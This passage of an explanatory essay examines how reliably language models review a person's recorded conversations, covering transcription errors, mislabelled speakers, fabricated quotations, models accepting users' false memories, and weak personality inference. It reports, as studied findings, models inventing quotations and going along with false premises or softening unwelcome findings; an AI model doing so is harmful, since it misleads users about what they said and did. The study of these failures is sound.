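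The argument for stopping there is that the teacher has information the program lacks. A low count might be a problem in a discussion of a novel but reasonable in a lesson spent preparing for an exam. The teacher is better at judging what each lesson needed, even though the program is better at counting across a whole term.

In *Measuring talking time with LLMs*, Anand reports asking a coding agent to estimate his share of the speaking time in each of his recorded conversations. In one interview where he asked the questions, he spoke for about 10% of the time, in turns of around 30 words. In another call, where he gave advice, he spoke for about 75%, in turns of around 120 words. "Dominates discussions", one of the flaws from his ChatGPT chats, would fit the advice call but not the interview. The speaking times are more useful than the label because they show him which kind of call he might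 want to change.

His review of the 78 daily calls, by contrast, mixes counting with judgement. According to ChatGPT, the calls were getting longer by 50 words a week, which meant more depth but also "more fatigue and decision drag". Fifty words take about 20 seconds to say. If the team met every weekday, the 78 calls covered about 16 weeks, and the last calls were only about five minutes longer than the first. The extra time might have tired people, but a word count can't show that, so someone who wanted only the measurement would keep the figure of 50 words a week and drop the claim about fatigue.

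Cheng and colleagues apply the approach to chats with an AI. Their tool goes through a person's chat history and estimates how often that person asks a model to settle a subjective personal question for them. Under its fairly strict rules, a request for "a good place to start" doesn't count, because it doesn't seek a single answer, and neither does telling the model "I am feeling sad". A model has to label each message, which takes more judgement than counting words. But the definition is the same for everyone, so another person can apply it to the same messages and compare the results.

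Anthropic similarly presents Reflect as a way to show users their patterns "without judgment" so that they can decide what to change. But Reflect also comments on users' skills, which goes beyond counting.

The drawback of measuring a single behaviour is that somebody has to choose it first. A person who doesn't know that they sulk after losing an argument won't ask how often they do it. An open-ended review might suggest the possibility, and the person could then define the behaviour and count it.

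### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions of fact.

1. **Does the report match what was said?** Both the people who trust a long archive and those who prefer a single count need the answer to be yes. If the quotations are invented or the words belong to the wrong speaker, neither approach works.
2. **Can a model tell what a person is like from how they talk?** Anand's first post assumes that it can. Willison's comparison with horoscopes is a reason to doubt it.
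3. **Does the model take the side of the person asking?** If it does, the most serious findings are the ones most likely to be missing or softened.
4. **Does the advice help people improve?** The writer of *What Are My Blind Spots?* found the list insightful and wasn't sure what, if anything, to do about it. Willison, for all his doubts, grants that even a horoscope can prompt someone to think about themselves.

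Most of the four views can be true together. Suppose a model correctly finds that you almost never attach a date to a promise, which you hadn't noticed. It then describes this as "high momentum" and concludes that you are afraid of commitment. The pattern is real, but the description is too kind and the fear is invented to explain it. You could have found the pattern, which is the useful part, by counting how many of your promises had dates.

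The views conflict over whether past conversations can show a person's character. If they can't, Anand was wrong to accept his 12 flaws immediately, however familiar they felt. The Atomic Object developer's account would still hold, because it depends only on the same trouble having come up in many sessions. The case for narrow measurement also goes too far if it rules out open-ended reading. rentierdigital didn't set out to count sessions that began without naming a project, and found that habit only because the report covered everything.

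## Does the report match what was said?

*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) gives the example of a man who said "I did look at that", which a speech-recognition program transcribed as "I didn't look at that". If he had been talking about a project plan, a review of the meeting could report that he came unprepared and quote him admitting it. The quotation would match the transcript, so he would have to play the recording to find the mistake.

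Errors can enter when a program turns speech into text, when a model reads the archive, or when a model writes the report. An error made at one stage looks like ordinary evidence at the next. Emails and chats avoid transcription errors because they were text from the start, but a model can still misread or misquote them.

### Wrong words

Harrington and colleagues tested CrisperWhisper, a version of OpenAI's widely used Whisper, under favourable conditions. They took about five minutes of conversation from each of thirteen young British men, who had talked in a quiet room with microphones round their necks, and cut out the other person's speech. About 10% of the transcript was still wrong. The men's Bradford and Leicester accents may have raised the figure, but even the top program on a public leaderboard gets 5% to 12% of words wrong in spontaneous speech.

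Most of the errors (59%) were substitutions, in which the program wrote something other than what the man had said. Of these, 88.5% changed the meaning, though sometimes only slightly, as when "I didn't know that" became "I don't know that". About half of the substitutions made no sense, so a reader can at least tell that something is wrong. But 26.5% made sense, sounded like the original and meant something different, which makes them hard to catch. There were roughly 210 of these in 65 minutes of speech, or three a minute.

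The program replaced and dropped pronouns more often than any other words, and a review depends heavily on them. When "both of us" becomes "both of you", a speaker who was sharing the blame seems to be blaming only the others. The program also left out hesitations. About 30% of the omissions came where speakers had paused, repeated themselves or started again, so a review will make people sound less hesitant than they were.

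The program also guessed at speech the researchers couldn't make out. Of 69 such passages, it wrote something for 57 and left out the other 12 without any mark. Marking each one "[inaudible]" would have been more useful, although models have drawn unsupported conclusions from that marker in classroom transcripts.

Some transcription programs write words when nobody is speaking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) summarises an earlier test in which one version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of clips that contained no speech. For *HALAS* (2026), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues had people check seven programs' transcripts of real earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors. Depending on the program, 21% to 44% of the segments contained invented words. The researchers picked segments on which the programs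 disagreed, so the rates for ordinary calls should be much lower. But the most common inventions included "okay", "yeah" and "thank you", and in a review an "okay" that nobody said can look like agreement to a plan.

Transcription programs now rarely invent text when the recording is good. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports inventions in about one English sample in 7,000 for most of the recent programs it compares on standard tests. Harrington and colleagues found only one error that resembled an invention, a fifteen-word remark that appeared twice. Programs still mishear words, though, and people catch fewer of these errors than they might expect. The researchers, who have phonetic training, missed several at first because reading the program's version affected what they heard. In a pilot study by Harrington and a colleague, fewer than half of the participants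 corrected the wrong place names and pronouns.

### Wrong speaker

Even when a transcript has every word right, a review can reverse who interrupted whom if the speakers' names are swapped. Suppose you are explaining a delay. You begin, "The supplier told me on Monday that", and Ana breaks in with "We've been over this." You reply, "Could I finish?" The transcription program separates the two voices and labels them Speaker 1 and Speaker 2. If the review tool then wrongly identifies Speaker 1 as Ana, the transcript shows you cutting her off and Ana asking to finish. The conversation still makes sense, so it contains no sign of the swap for the model to detect, and the review would advise you to let Ana finish.

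If the program had mislabelled only Ana's line, you would seem to interrupt yourself, and you would probably notice, though software may not. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) describes such errors as often easy for a person to spot but "impossible to reliably classify algorithmically from the transcript alone".

Researchers measure how well a program tracks who is speaking by the share of speaking time it gets wrong, counting speech it misses, noise it mistakes for speech, and speech it assigns to the wrong person. *Benchmarking Diarization Models* (Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) tested five programs on 196.6 hours of phone calls, meetings and broadcasts in five languages. The best, PyannoteAI, got 11.2% of speaking time wrong overall and 6.6% in English.

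Accuracy depends heavily on the kind of meeting. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) gives error rates for seven American local-government meetings. In formal council meetings, the program got at most 6.8% of the time wrong. In one city's school-committee and subcommittee sessions, where the audio was noisier and people talked over each other, it got 17% to 22% wrong. People who ask a model whether they interrupt too much are likely to be in meetings like these.

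Office meetings can be harder still. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (Vispute, Mishra and Saxena, 2026) tested five commercial services on 129 meetings, each recorded by a single device in the room, with about 30% of the speech overlapping. When a word counted as correct only if the transcript also gave it to the right person, error rates ran from 34% to 55%. Including speaker errors raised ElevenLabs' rate, the lowest, from 30% to 34%, but raised Deepgram's from 32% to 55%. The researchers work for Foyer, which has a competing system, but that system did slightly worse than ElevenLabs on this measure.

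Errors are worst for interruptions, because identifying them depends on exactly when each person starts and stops. Lanzendörfer and colleagues found that the pieces of speech the programs missed lasted about a third of a second on average, and mostly came at the beginnings and ends of longer turns. That can be the difference between interrupting someone and answering promptly. Four of the five services that Vispute and colleagues tested also assign each word or segment to only one speaker, so their transcripts record almost no overlapping speech. If Ana murmurs "right" while you are speaking, the transcript may split your sentence in two around it, making her encouragement look like an interruption.

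With an archive, the program also has to recognise the same person from one meeting to the next. Vispute and colleagues passed each service's labels to a program that matches voices across recordings. The office meetings involved 12 people, but the program found 14 to 16 with ElevenLabs' labels and 75 with PyannoteAI's own labels, an average of about six per person. If an archive lists you as six different people, a habit that appears in every meeting could look like a few isolated incidents.

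Video calls can avoid much of this if the service labels each participant's audio separately. But when colleagues share a laptop, the service may put everything they say under one name.

### Reading a long archive

If the archive fits in the model's context window, a user can load all of it, though the model may not attend to every part equally. For a larger archive, a program can search for passages whose meaning seems closest to the question and give the model only those. Models can also summarise the archive in stages, as /insights does, and answer from the summaries.

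Searching works well for "What did I promise Ana about the budget?" because one or two passages probably hold the answer. It works badly for "Do I keep my promises?" because the evidence is scattered over months and much of it won't resemble the question. Summaries can cover all those months, but the model selected what to include in them before anyone asked about promises.

Developers often test these methods on LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions that Wu and colleagues published in 2024. According to *MemFit* (2026), each question in the standard version comes with about 48 past chats between a user and an assistant, or 115,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant. To answer 133 of the questions, a system has to combine or compare information from several chats. Thirty of the questions, including some of those 133, are about something that never came up, and the system should decline to answer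 them.

Scores have risen quickly. *Beyond Recall* (May 2026) puts published results between 68% and 85%. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) mentions a system whose developers reported 95.60% in August. The developers didn't say which version of the test they used, and an easier version includes only the chats that contain the evidence, about two per question.

Even if that score comes from the standard version, it doesn't show that the system can tell when something never happened. A score of 95.60% means 22 wrong answers out of 500. If all 22 were among the 30 questions about things that never came up, the system would have answered nearly three-quarters of the questions it should have declined. That case is extreme, but it is consistent with the overall score. Anyone choosing a system for a review should look for the score on those 30 questions.

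A larger limitation, according to *Beyond Recall*, is that every answer in LongMemEval is a fact somebody stated in the chats. For example, a user who mentions adopting a dog in March might later ask when they adopted it. But people seldom say that they are changing the subject to avoid an argument, so a model reviewing their meetings has to recognise when they do. It also has to check every meeting for this, whereas a typical LongMemEval question depends on about two chats.

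Language models find a single piece of evidence more easily than they combine several. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) includes results from LoCoMo, an older test based on long conversations between two people. With a basic search, GPT-4o-mini answered 63% of questions correctly when the answer lay in one place, but only 34% when it had to combine information from several sessions. With the best of the four memory systems tested, the figures were 83% and 69%. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and current models would probably do better on both kinds of question, but the results still show how much accuracy depends on the software that selects what the model reads.

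Newer tests are closer to a real archive. *DeferMem* (2026) describes a larger version of LongMemEval with about 500 chats and 1.5 million tokens per question, too much for a one-million-token context window. *MemOps* (2026) lists two tests with more than two speakers. EverMemBench covers several people and groups at a scale of about a million tokens. In GroupMemBench, the same sentence can have different consequences depending on who says it, just as "I'll send it tomorrow" is your promise only if you said it.

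A model can also find the right evidence but describe it wrongly. *COACH meets QUORUM* (2026) evaluates a health-counselling system that uses a table of the user's data to answer questions. The model found the relevant information for 97% of its claims, but only 79% of its claims about the user's patterns agreed with the data. In some cases it overgeneralised, reporting a pattern despite strong counterexamples. A year of meetings is messier than a table, so this problem is unlikely to be smaller in a review of conversations.

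### Quotations

In September 2024, Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues gave Microsoft's Copilot the interviews and documents from five published health studies (*Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, 2025). They asked it to identify themes and support them with quotations, then searched the source material for each quotation. On average, 57.5% of the quotations were fabricated and 36.0% were exact. Most of the real quotations came from the first two or three pages, although some of the datasets were more than 150 pages long.

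The rate varied greatly between datasets, and Copilot gave only about a dozen quotations for each, so the average is a rough guide. A *Correction* (2025) replaced the supplementary tables of quotations and themes and a supplementary figure on accuracy, but it lists no change to the article's percentages. Jowsey and colleagues also couldn't find 14.8% of the quotations that human researchers had used in the original published papers.

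De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, blamed the method, because the prompt had asked Copilot to do the entire analysis of a large dataset at once. He repeated the work on one of the five datasets with GPT-4o, giving it one interview at a time. Copilot had produced eight quotations for that dataset, seven fabricated and one inexact. De Paoli collected 273 with GPT-4o. He checked 21 and found all of them in the interviews, though four had words missing from the middle.

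This is a large improvement, but the sample is small. If one in ten of the 273 quotations had been invented, a random sample of 21 would contain none of them about a tenth of the time. De Paoli also changed the model, the prompt and the amount of text at the same time, so his result doesn't show which change helped. Missing words matter more in a review than they did in his study. For example, "I'd say no if we had a choice" becomes a refusal if the model drops the last five words.

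How often a model quotes people word for word depends partly on its training. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (Chen and Ou, 2026) tested a small model, Breeze-7B, on extracting parents' worries from ten made-up interviews, along with quotations from the parents. The model copied only 25% of the quotations word for word, but 81% after further training on 582 examples of the task.

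Most recent models will copy exactly without such training if the prompt asks them to. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had fourteen models answer 222 questions from medical guidelines and attach a verbatim quotation to every claim. Claude Opus 5 did so for 98.0% of its claims, but a second model judged that the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%. Usually the quotation supported only part of the claim. The missing support was often elsewhere in the guidelines. When the researchers searched for better quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims that were fully supported rose to 85.1%.

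Guidelines are much clearer than conversation, so the figures may not apply to meetings, but a review could have the same gap. A genuine quotation in which you suggest that "maybe we could" look at the timeline again proves that you said it, but not that the project was late, that Sarah missed the hint or that you often do this. Newer models are much less likely to invent a quotation when asked for an exact one, so the claim beside it now needs more of the reader's attention.

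Summaries can repeat errors from a transcript without including a quotation to check. Harrington and colleagues warn that where a program both transcribes and summarises a conversation, the person responsible may check only the summary. If "I didn't look at that" becomes "he had not reviewed the plan", the summary does not show the original words. It is still an open question how many transcription errors survive in summaries, and both Harrington and colleagues and Vispute and colleagues leave it to future work.

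### Events that never happened

A user can also introduce the error through the wording of a question. "Why did I lose my temper with Ana in March?" assumes that it happened, so if it didn't, the model has to contradict the user to answer correctly. Asking "Did I lose my temper with Ana in March?" lets the model answer no without contradicting the user.

OP-Bench, the test by Hu and colleagues, includes 200 questions of this kind. The researchers took long conversations from LoCoMo, treated one speaker as the user, and wrote plausible but false memories for that person. One question is "Do you remember when I told you I studied abroad in Germany?", put to a model whose stored memories include an interest in travel but no such conversation. Another model scores the answers on a scale from 0, for going along with the false memory, to 100, for fully resisting it. (The paper gives the scale as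 0 to 1 and prints the results as percentages.)

| Model | Score without stored memories | Score with stored memories, across four systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.5 | 22.2 to 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.4 | 14.0 to 17.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.8 | 16.7 to 26.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.9 | 18.5 to 25.8 |

These scores exaggerate how often a model would do this in everyday use. Reviewers kept a question only if they thought the answer given with memories was worse than the one given without, which biased the questions against memory. The models are also older than those most people now use. But the same filter should have favoured the answers given without memories, and three of the four models still tended to go along with the false memory when they had no stored conversations.

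Hu and colleagues also found a likely reason why memories make things worse. When they asked questions unrelated to the stored conversations, the memory systems usually returned something anyway, and the models gave the retrieved memories more weight than the question. In a review, a search for the day you lost your temper with Ana might return a slightly tense exchange about invoices. The model could then use the date, colleague and quotations from that exchange to describe a quarrel that never took place.

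Telling the model to ignore irrelevant memories helped only partly. Methods of this kind that worked better on OP-Bench tended to reduce the model's recall of past events more. Drobinin's rule about first-person wording involved a similar trade-off.

### Why code should do the counting

A model that answers from a search can count only what the search returns. In OP-Bench, the search returned five memories per question. If you interrupted Ana forty times and the search finds five of those interruptions, the model can report five or guess. Loading the whole archive removes that limit, but the model can still skip a passage, and you couldn't tell from the total. Anthropic's warning that the proportions in Reflect may be inaccurate applies to any figure a model estimates this way.

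A short script goes through every line, applies the same rule each time and gives the same total on every run. Most people can ask a chatbot that runs code to write and run one for them. A script can also count what a review tends to leave out, such as meetings with no interruptions.

Some counts require judgement first. No simple rule will find every promise you made, because "leave it with me" is a promise and "I promise you, it was awful" isn't. The model can list each promise with its line number and whether it came with a date, and the script can count the list. The model may still miss some promises or include things that aren't promises, but you can read the list and correct it, which you couldn't do if you only had a total.

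A script can't correct swapped labels, though. It also can't count how often you talked over Ana if the transcript shows only one speaker at a time, because the file doesn't contain the overlap. You would need the recording for that.

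## Can a model tell what a person is like from how they talk?

Suppose a review gets every word and speaker right. It reports that colleagues challenged you ten times in 15 project meetings, and that you changed the subject eight of those times. It also describes you as anxious. You could check the pattern by reading the ten passages, but they wouldn't be enough to check whether you are anxious, because calling someone anxious partly means comparing them with other people.

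Researchers get round this by testing many people. They have a model score each person's traits from something that person said or wrote. Each person also fills in a validated questionnaire, meaning one whose scores earlier studies found to be fairly steady and related to how people behave. The researchers then compare the two sets of scores.

Most of these studies use the Big Five, the personality traits psychologists measure most often: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood).

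### How to read a correlation

The usual measure of agreement is the correlation, r. It is 1 if the model's scores rise exactly in step with the questionnaire's, 0 if the two have no such relationship, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Squaring r gives the share of variance the two sets of scores have in common, so a correlation of 0.27 means they share about 7%.

Suppose a model sorts people into a more anxious half and a less anxious half. If its scores have a correlation of 0.27 with people's questionnaire scores, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve, it would put about 59% of people in the same half as the questionnaire does. Flipping a coin would get 50% right. That improvement could be useful to someone studying thousands of people, but it is very little to go on if you are deciding whether you are anxious.

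A correlation also doesn't measure the overall level of the scores. A model that rates everybody a point too high can still have a perfect correlation, because it puts people in the right order.

### What 518 interviews showed

*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) is the test closest to a review of recorded speech. It used interviews with 555 American adults, including firefighters, students and people with multiple sclerosis, who had taken part in studies of how people cope with stress. Interviewers asked about recent experiences, recorded the answers and had them transcribed. In the same session, participants rated themselves from 1 to 5 on ten short statements, two for each of five personality traits. Complete scores were available for 518 people.

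Three models read the transcripts: GPT-4.1 Mini, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3, and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The highest correlation was 0.27, for the single statement "tends to be lazy". For a whole trait, the highest was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and no model exceeded 0.15 on any of the other four. For "is outgoing, sociable", all three correlations were negative. Other studies have found extraversion one of the easier traits to detect, so this odd result is a reason not to rely too heavily on this dataset alone.

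The researchers also sorted the scores into low, moderate and high bands and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa stayed below 0.10. Results were much better on a looser measure that also accepted a neighbouring band, with most predictions meeting it over 70% of the time. But a model could score 100% on that measure by rating everyone "moderate", without reading any of the conversations. Llama came close to doing this in a later version of the study, *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025). When the researchers told it to reason step by step, its scores bunched in the middle, and it reached 100% on the looser measure for three traits.

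In one example from the later version, a participant described a week full of recruitment events, group activities and friends. The model scored this person 4.5 out of 5 for extraversion, but the person's own score was 2.0. A quiet person can have a busy week, and may even talk about it more because it was unusual. A model reviewing a month of meetings could make the same mistake if the month included a product launch.

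The researchers may have made the task harder than necessary. Before giving the models the transcripts, they removed common words using a standard list. That list includes "I", "do" and "not", so "I do not enjoy parties" would become "enjoy parties". All the models were also fairly small, and they were old by late 2026. The later version added GPT-5 Mini, which did no better.

The same group returned to the interviews in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, October 2026). They kept the transcripts in conversational form and refined the prompts, but GPT-5 mini's results were still weak and inconsistent, so stripping out words probably wasn't the main problem. No one has yet tested whether a full-sized current model would do better on these interviews.

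The group then trained GPT-4.1 mini on the interviews and questionnaire scores of about 80% of the participants and tested it on the rest. In the better of two attempts, the correlation rose to 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness. The same model had reached only 0.25 when simply asked, so the transcripts contained a good deal of information that it hadn't been using. But part of the gain could come from differences between the five separate studies that supplied the participants. If firefighters rate themselves as more conscientious than students do, a model could improve just by learning to recognise firefighters.

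*Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* also found that models did worst without special training. Someone who pastes transcripts into a chatbot for review is using a model without that training, because it hasn't been shown a few hundred other people's meetings along with their questionnaire scores.

### The same answer every time

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Mini score the same interview three times for 50 of the participants. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement between runs was above 0.80 for all five traits and 1.00 for conscientiousness. The model gave essentially the same conscientiousness scores every time, but they had a correlation of only 0.25 with what people reported about themselves.

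The second run uses the same words as the first, so if the model mistakes a busy week for an outgoing personality once, it will probably do so again.

A larger study found the same gap between consistency and validity. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025) had two models rate the personalities of 1,214 Italian Facebook users from two years of posts, ten times for each year. For agreeableness, the agreement between Gemini 1.5 Pro's runs was about 0.98. But even after the researchers averaged the scores across all runs, both models and both years, the correlation with people's own agreeableness scores was 0.24. Across the five traits, the correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.31.

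Asking a different model isn't much of a check either. In the interview study, none of the three models' neuroticism scores correlated above 0.15 with the questionnaire, yet the models agreed with one another more closely on neuroticism than on any other trait, at 0.76 on a similar scale. Models learn from much the same text and may well share the same stereotypes of how a nervous person talks. Telling them to reason step by step reduced their agreement on the five traits to between 0.11 and 0.34, without making them reliably more accurate. Step-by-step reasoning in support of a trait claim is therefore not a sign that the claim is right.

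A model's ratings can also be inconsistent, particularly when it is judging a moment instead of a whole person. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* (Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska, 2026), three models rated 15 Polish call-centre conversations, divided into 552 segments averaging under six seconds. Each model rated them four times on measures such as emotion, engagement and style. Of 213 measures, only 31 were highly repeatable in all three models, and only nine of those had nearly the same values across models.

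Counts and lengths were more repeatable than interpretations. A newer version of Gemini was more repeatable than the older one on most kinds of measure, but less repeatable on those meant to capture a person's preferences and style, so the same request could become less dependable after an update. The study tested only repeatability, so even the nine best measures could be wrong.

A comment about one moment, such as "you sounded defensive at 14:05", may not appear if you run the review again, and if it doesn't, you can drop it. A general judgment such as "you are a defensive person" will probably reappear because the model is summing up the same large body of text each time, so the repetition doesn't confirm it.

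### Studies with better results

The strongest evidence that models can do this comes from Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. Participants either recorded whatever was passing through their minds or kept short daily video diaries, and seven commercial models with no special training scored each person on the Big Five. The models' scores matched participants' own ratings about as well as ratings by friends and family usually do in published research, or better. The average of the seven models' scores did best. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes, which is hard to explain if the models were only producing stereotypes.

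The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, an article publicising the study, suggests that AI may understand you "maybe even better than your close family and friends". It later explains that the study didn't test the models against anyone's friends or family. The comparison is with figures from separate research on different people.

*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* reports that models' ratings of people's psychological symptoms, based on a few minutes of audio, had an average correlation of 0.42 with self-reports. Earlier reviews put the correlation at 0.43 to 0.45 for ratings by people who know the person, such as relatives and clinicians. By comparison, a model's correlation of 0.27 is less weak than "7% of variance" makes it sound, but it would be unwise to accept either a model's or a relative's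 view of your character without question.

A model may also do better if it can ask questions. Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, had 33 people hold 20 short chats with Gemini 2.5 Flash, each built around a question chosen to bring out one trait. Gemini asked, for example, whether they would rather be alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. A separate model then scored all the chats. The correlation between its scores and those from a 50-item questionnaire ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. These figures are rough because only 33 people took part, and the true correlation for agreeableness could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.64.

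The table converts each correlation into the share of people a model would place in the correct half, again assuming bell curves.

| Who judged, and from what | Correlation with self-report | Placed in the correct half |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues: untrained models, interviews | 0.25 at best | 58% |
| Marengo and colleagues: untrained models, Facebook posts | 0.18 to 0.31 | 56% to 60% |
| Matšenas and colleagues: untrained model, answers to chosen questions | 0.38 to 0.58 | 62% to 70% |
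| Untrained models, symptoms from brief diaries | 0.42 on average | 64% |
| People who know the person, symptoms | 0.43 to 0.45 | 64% to 65% |
| Zhu and colleagues: trained model, interviews, two best traits | 0.63 and 0.72 | 72% and 75% |

The material may explain much of the difference. Someone speaking their thoughts aloud, or answering a question designed to show how sociable they are, reveals more about their personality than someone in a meeting, where people follow an agenda and much of what they say depends on their job. Someone who chairs meetings will sound organised and assertive in them, whatever they are like at home. Trait scores from meetings are probably less accurate than those from private diaries.

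*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) used data much more like a chat archive. Twenty people chatted casually for about a month with Day, a bot running on Claude Sonnet 4. A model then used the chats to fill in a 57-item questionnaire about each person's values, such as tradition, achievement and care for nature. The correlation between its answers and the person's own was about 0.58. On a six-point scale, the model gave the same score as the person 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Random guesses would come within one point at most half the time.

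The 0.58 shouldn't go in the table. It measures agreement across 19 values, and most people rank values in a similar order, with kindness usually near the top and power over others near the bottom. A model that had no information about you could therefore reach some of that agreement by describing a typical person. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own questionnaire to the one based on their chats.

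### Why "spot on" is weak evidence

People also often accept a description of a typical person as an accurate description of themselves. In an experiment published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test. A week later, he handed each of them what was presented as a sketch of their own personality, but all the sketches contained the same 13 statements, taken mostly from an astrology book. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students gave the sketch an average rating of 4.26 for how well it captured them.

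This is the Barnum effect. Some of Forer's statements were true of almost everyone, such as that the reader needs other people's admiration. Others covered both possibilities, such as that the reader is sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved. In a model's review, "You can be too hard on yourself" would also fit most readers.

Matšenas and colleagues asked participants how accurate each profile felt, and the chat and questionnaire profiles both averaged about 4 out of 5. Forer's students gave much the same rating to a fake profile, so these ratings can't show that either profile was right. The two profiles also differed systematically on agreeableness and extraversion, yet participants rated them about equally accurate on those traits too. People who found one profile accurate tended to find the other accurate, so the ratings may partly reflect how readily a person agrees with any profile.

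The study didn't include a fake profile, so it can't show how much of the rating of 4 came from the Barnum effect. Part of Yun and colleagues' study was closer to Forer's test. A model wrote four versions of how each participant might answer five questions. Participants rated each version from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me") without knowing how it had been produced.

| What the model worked from | Average, converted to 0–100% |
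|---|---|
| The person's chats | 77% |
| The person's values questionnaire | 73% |
| Random values | 51% |
| Values opposite to the person's | 35% |

Answers based on the chats scored 26 points higher than answers based on random values, so the chats clearly helped. But the random-value answers still scored in the middle of the scale, and some participants said those answers were pleasant or general enough to suit anyone. Participants could also see all four versions for each question, which made the bad ones easier to spot. Someone reading a single review has no such comparison unless they arrange one, for example with a review of a stranger.

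Feeling that a portrait of you is accurate is only weak evidence that it is. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that nine in ten people would recognise themselves in an accurate portrait and eight in ten in a generic one. If your portrait is equally likely to be either, the fact that it feels right raises the chance that it is the accurate one from 50% to 53%. So Anand would probably have called his flaws "spot on" even if the portrait had been generic.

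A model's explanation can also change what feels right to a person. One of Yun and colleagues' participants had rated himself 5 out of 6 for caring about his country's security. The model gave him 2 because he had never mentioned the subject to Day. After reading its explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something. But a fluent explanation made him doubt his own answer, even though the model's only evidence was his silence on a topic that rarely comes up in casual chat.

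### The questionnaire can be wrong too

A defender of the models could reply that these studies all measure accuracy against people's descriptions of themselves, which are often wrong. *Language-based personality assessment from life narratives* points out that self-reports depend on how well people know themselves and can be biased. Matšenas and colleagues go further and call checking a model against self-reports "inherently circular", because nobody can observe a true personality directly.

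Some of the errors in people's questionnaire answers are mundane. One of Yun and colleagues' participants realised that she had misread some of the questions and that the model had understood them correctly. Another thought that Koreans like her tend to choose answers in the middle. Short questionnaires are also imprecise. Marengo and colleagues used one with two items for each trait, and people's answers to the two agreeableness items were only loosely related. Even a perfect judge of character would give ratings that had a correlation well below 1 with a measure like that.

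Other people sometimes judge you more accurately than you judge yourself. In a 2010 study, the psychologist Simine Vazire found that friends' ratings predicted people's scores on intelligence and creativity tests better than self-ratings did, but that people were better judges of their own anxiety. This makes sense, because your friends can't feel your heart racing, and you have a motive to overrate your own intelligence. If a model resembles an outside observer, a finding that you talk over people deserves more attention than a finding that you are secretly afraid of them.

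The reply is right that a low correlation doesn't prove the model is the one making the mistakes, but it doesn't prove that the model has detected something you've missed either. A review can surprise you only where the model disagrees with your questionnaire answers, since those answers are what you already believe. A study based on self-reports can't show which is right in those cases, so you need other evidence, such as a colleague's opinion or a count of what you actually did.

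A model's rating can still prompt useful reflection when it differs from the person's own. Another participant in Yun and colleagues' study had rated herself 5 out of 6 on caring for nature, and the model gave her 2. She thought this was partly fair, since she cares a lot but does little about it. The questionnaire had measured her attitude, while the model's rating was based only on what she talked about doing.

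### The part of you that the archive contains

All of this assumes that the archive is a reasonable sample of the person. Chats with an AI usually aren't, because they are biased towards problems, and this can make someone seem much more anxious than they are. Suppose you make 400 decisions in a year and feel anxious about 20 of them. You take 16 of those 20 to a chatbot, along with 19 of the 380 that don't worry you. You were then anxious about 46% of the 35 decisions in the archive, but only 5% of all the decisions you made.

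If you mostly talk to a model about decisions that worry you, it could read every chat correctly and still wrongly conclude that you are an anxious person. Running it again, using a better model, or adding another year of chats collected the same way wouldn't help. The description might feel accurate to you because you also tend to remember the decisions that worried you.

People in Yun and colleagues' study noticed that their conversations showed only part of who they were. One said that if she kept talking about her job, the model would base its impression of her on that one part of her life. Another compared herself to the moon, which shows observers only one side. Their archives were probably broader than most, because the researchers had told Day to behave like a friend and bring up new topics. An archive full of requests to fix spreadsheets and soften emails shows even less of a person.

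Other archives are skewed in their own ways. Messages to a close friend, for example, may show you mainly when one of you has something to complain about. The scores also depend on when the text was written. When Marengo and colleagues compared the models' scores for two consecutive years of the same people's posts, the correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.60. People's personalities don't usually change that much in a year, so much of the difference probably came from what they happened to post.

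The model should make only claims that the archived chats can support. It can say that you asked for reassurance in 16 of the 35 decisions you brought to the chatbot this year, and you can check this by opening the chats. To say that you are anxious, it would also need evidence about the 365 decisions you didn't bring to the chatbot and about other people. The narrower claim is also more useful if you want to change something, because it describes what you did and when.

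## Does the model take the side of the person asking?

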